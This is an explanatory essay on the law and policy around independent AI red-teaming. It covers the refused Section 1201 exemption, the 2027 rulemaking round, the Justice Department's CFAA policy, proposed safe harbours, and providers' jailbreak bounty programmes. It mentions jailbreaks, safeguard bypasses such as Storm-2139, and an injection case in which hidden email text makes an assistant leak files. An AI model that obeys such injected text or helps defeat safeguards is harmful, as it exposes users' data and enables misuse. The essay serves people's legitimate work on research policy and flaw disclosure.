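Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from Section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. One exemption already protects good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models.

Weiss did not attend the hearing, and others took over the argument, mainly the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, and HackerOne, a company that runs programmes in which businesses reward people for reporting flaws. They wanted the exemption to cover research on "trustworthiness", including whether models produce harmful output such as discrimination, sexual images and copyright infringement. HackerOne (2024) argued that laws aimed at malicious hackers had discouraged honest researchers, especially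 when companies used those laws to avoid bad publicity. HackerOne also had a commercial interest, since it earns money when companies invite outsiders to test their products.

Most opponents came from the software and entertainment industries. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the trade group ACT feared damage to "all software markets". The bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it. A coalition of copyright owners objected that the researchers had not identified a lock or explained how they would get past it. None of the leading AI providers filed an opposition.

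Parts of the government supported the research. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems, and Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter. The Office must consult the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The NTIA favoured allowing the research through an exemption similar to the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

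### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed with the researchers that AI services probably contain copyrighted programs and that testing them for trustworthiness probably does not infringe the copyright. But she recommended refusing the exemption because she thought providers were stopping the research through their terms of use and their power to close accounts, not through Section 1201. Providers could continue to do this whatever the Librarian decided.

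The researchers' own evidence supported her. They cited a paper that found independent testing had concentrated on Meta's open-weight models, because researchers could run those on their own machines and had no account to lose. In August the Hacking Policy Council (2024) pointed to the many people who had signed a public letter calling for legal protection. The signatures showed that researchers were worried, but not that they were worried about Section 1201 in particular.

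The proposed wording was also flawed because it covered only testing "with the authorization of the owner or operator" of the system. It would have excluded researchers without the provider's permission, who were the only ones who needed an exemption. The Office therefore analysed the request as if it covered unauthorised tests of online services, and refused that too.

The refusal helped researchers in one respect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* interprets it as confirming that neither using jailbreak prompts nor opening a new account after a ban violates Section 1201 by itself. An exemption might have left some people, such as curious hobbyists, worse off by implying that jailbreaking was unlawful for anyone who did not meet its conditions. It also would not have protected a researcher who shared a program for getting past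 safeguards, because these exemptions cover the act of circumvention but not the supply of tools.

The Office's opinion does not bind courts, however. If the Virginia court in the Storm-2139 case accepted Microsoft's argument that getting past a content filter is circumvention, no exemption would protect researchers. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says that the Office's ruling reduced the legal risk but gave less protection than the company had requested.

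According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Perlmutter acknowledged that the research was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help. The Office also invited researchers to apply again if they could show that Section 1201 itself was obstructing them.

### The round that ends in 2027

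The next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' comments, 22 February 2027 for opponents' comments and 22 March 2027 for replies. On 28 October 2026 the Office said it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine in full. The exemption for security research, which the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin had petitioned to renew, should therefore continue until October 2030.

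Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the Office also received 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions, which it grouped into ten classes. The six classes Gayed names concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two uses of video games, and none of them would cover tests of AI safeguards. Petitions closed on 24 August, so if the other four classes do not cover such tests either, researchers will have to wait for the next round, and a new exemption could not normally start before October 2030.

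A new request would have better evidence than Weiss had. In 2024 nobody could cite a provider that had treated an AI safeguard as a lock under Section 1201. Microsoft has since made that argument in federal court. Storm-2139 allegedly used stolen keys to resell access to Microsoft's service, so the case does not show that Microsoft would sue researchers. But the legal argument about the filter does not depend on the defendants' motives.

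### What the Justice Department's policy covers

The Justice Department's 2022 policy directs federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against people who intended and carried out only good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used primarily to improve the security or safety of the kind of device or service accessed, or of its users. The department took the definition from the Copyright Office's exemption for security research, so a project that falls outside one usually falls outside the other.

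Some tests of AI models clearly reveal security flaws in the ordinary sense, such as showing that hidden text in an email can make an assistant leak files. A jailbreak that produces working malware is slightly harder to classify, because the provider's own systems remain secure. There is still a good argument that a safeguard people can defeat is a vulnerability, and that reporting it makes the service safer.

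Research on bias fits the policy poorly. Suppose a researcher finds that a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The tool is unfair, but no attacker has exploited it, and calling the bias a security flaw would stretch the definition far. The word "safety" in the policy does not help, because it describes how the researcher must use the results, not what they may test for.

Many bias tests need no protection from the CFAA, because the researcher only has to ask ordinary questions from a valid account. Under the reasoning in *Sandvig*, the case about testing job websites, this would be true even if the account details were false. The legal risk is greatest for someone who continues after a personal warning, as Power did after Facebook's letter.

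HackerOne's *Public Policy*, a list of the company's submissions to governments, includes a request of 16 April 2024 for a charging policy that would protect independent research on AI trustworthiness. The US Justice Department had written in support of such research the day before. It does not appear to have extended its charging policy by early December 2026, though it could do so without Congress. A broader policy would not stop state prosecutors from bringing charges under their states' computer-crime laws.

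### Two kinds of safe harbour

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked providers to make two voluntary promises.

Under the legal safe harbour, a provider promises not to sue people who test its model in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour protects the same people from losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues recognised that a provider may not want to judge in advance who deserves this protection, and may favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. They therefore suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or letting suspended researchers appeal through a fair and transparent process.

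The available protections cover different risks:

| Measure | Closed account | Contract claim | Section 1201 claim | CFAA lawsuit | Federal CFAA prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 exemption | No | No | Yes, but not for supplying tools | No | No |
| Justice Department policy | No | No | No | No | Yes in most cases, for security research |
| Legal safe harbour | No | Yes | Yes, if the provider owns the software | Yes, if the provider is the one suing | Mostly, because the owner has allowed the access |
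| Technical safe harbour | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Even if the 2024 petition had succeeded, it would have dealt with one of the less likely risks. Only providers can remove the most common one, either voluntarily or because Congress requires them to.

A provider's promise covers only its own systems, so a researcher who wants to test a hospital's chatbot built on Claude also needs the hospital's permission. The provider also cannot permit something that is a crime in itself, which is why Britain needs a special defence for people who test whether models can produce child abuse images.

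### What the providers offer

Few providers have made anything like these promises for jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the leading companies' arrangements in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

| Provider and subject | Who can take part | Payment | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons | Applicants it accepts | Yes, a bounty | Covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
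| Anthropic, the same kinds of weapons | Applicants it accepts | Yes, a bounty | Participants need consent to disclose a jailbreak, even a repaired one |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | No | No secrecy agreement; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected companies |
| Google DeepMind | Jailbreaks excluded from its programme for reporting flaws | None for jailbreaks | No agreement, because there is no programme |
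| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Jailbreaks excluded from its bounty; reports go to an email address | None for jailbreaks | No agreement, because there is no programme |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | None for jailbreaks | No agreement, because there is no programme |

In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered bounties of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that it can keep secret, so a researcher who needs the money has a reason not to publish. Researchers may publish the jailbreaks they report through Anthropic's unpaid programme, which HackerOne hosts. Anthropic announced that programme when it brought Fable back, and Gleave attributes the programme's openness to government pressure.

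Some secrecy is justified, because a working jailbreak can help a criminal until the provider fixes the flaw. Software security researchers traditionally keep a flaw secret for a few months, after which they may publish. A confidentiality agreement with no end date is much more restrictive and can also prevent useful warnings. If a jailbreak works on both ChatGPT and Gemini, a researcher who has reported it under OpenAI's terms may not be free to tell Google.

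Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons are adequate for reporting a rude answer but leave no room to explain a method for getting a model to give instructions for a weapon. Anthropic's repair of Fable also weakens Google's argument, since Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in about two weeks, though this led to more false alarms.

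A reporting address is of little use if nobody reads the reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with screenshots of several dangerous answers, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. A report on file could help a family like the Raines prove that a provider had foreseen a particular misuse, which gives providers a reason to avoid receiving reports. But avoiding them is a poor legal strategy, because product liability generally depends on what a maker could reasonably have foreseen as well as what it knew. A jury might also be harsher on a company that had refused to accept reports.

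Gleave and Barton-Cooper want providers to publish the standards by which they judge jailbreaks, accept reports all year and keep only the harmful answers and full prompts secret. They would eventually like an independent body to receive each report, grade it and warn every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the same process. The tool can make reporting easier but still depends on providers choosing to respond.

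### Would attackers claim to be researchers?

The spies who used Claude Code told it that they worked for security firms. If a provider relaxed its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals could get around them by making that claim.

Neither kind of safe harbour requires a provider to switch off its safeguards, because a researcher testing a safeguard needs it to stay on. The legal promise changes only what the provider may do afterwards, which is of very little use to an attacker. Foreign spies do not expect Anthropic to sue them, and the promise would not excuse a break-in at another company. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, presumably without regard to whether it has permission.

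The conditions proposed for the legal safe harbour would also exclude the people in the earlier cases. Storm-2139 allegedly used stolen keys and sold access. The laboratories accused of distillation reported no flaw and wanted the answers for their own models. If OpenEvidence's allegations were true, Pathway was a competitor looking for a secret. The Justice Department likewise says of its own policy that a claim to be doing research is "not a free pass" for people who act in bad faith, such as someone who demands money to keep quiet about a flaw.

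The objection is more serious for the technical safe harbour. Suspending an account is often the fastest way to stop an attack, so an attacker with a protected account could gain time. Gleave and Barton-Cooper would have their independent body check the identity of everyone who submits reports. That check must not rely on public details alone. Louis Mullie allegedly got into OpenEvidence with a medical professional's number that anyone could look up, and a researcher's name and university are just as public. The university would have to confirm that the person asking is the researcher it employs.

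Limits on volume would help against distillation. Suppose each protected account could send 1,000 requests a day, which is enough for many studies. A laboratory would need 640 such accounts, each with a separate verified identity, to match the 28.8 million exchanges of the alleged Alibaba campaign in the same 45 days. Buying ordinary accounts from a reseller would be much easier. A provider could also stop protected accounts from connecting the model to outside networks, which would make those accounts useless for a campaign like the one through Claude Code.

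Some risk would remain, because a verified researcher can still turn dishonest or have their password stolen. The provider should therefore keep the power to pause a protected account at once if it sees signs of an attack on somebody else, but it should then give the researcher a prompt explanation and an independent appeal. A short pause would do an honest researcher little harm, unlike a permanent ban that nobody reviews.

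Vetting favours people backed by institutions, but many skilled jailbreakers are hobbyists, and some users find serious flaws by accident. Providers could deal with this by applying different conditions to the two promises. Anyone who reports a flaw promptly, harms nobody and keeps the dangerous details private should be safe from a lawsuit, even if they didn't register first. Only people who want protection from suspension would need to prove who they are in advance. The European Union already vets researchers who study social media. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers approved by national authorities can obtain data from the largest platforms.
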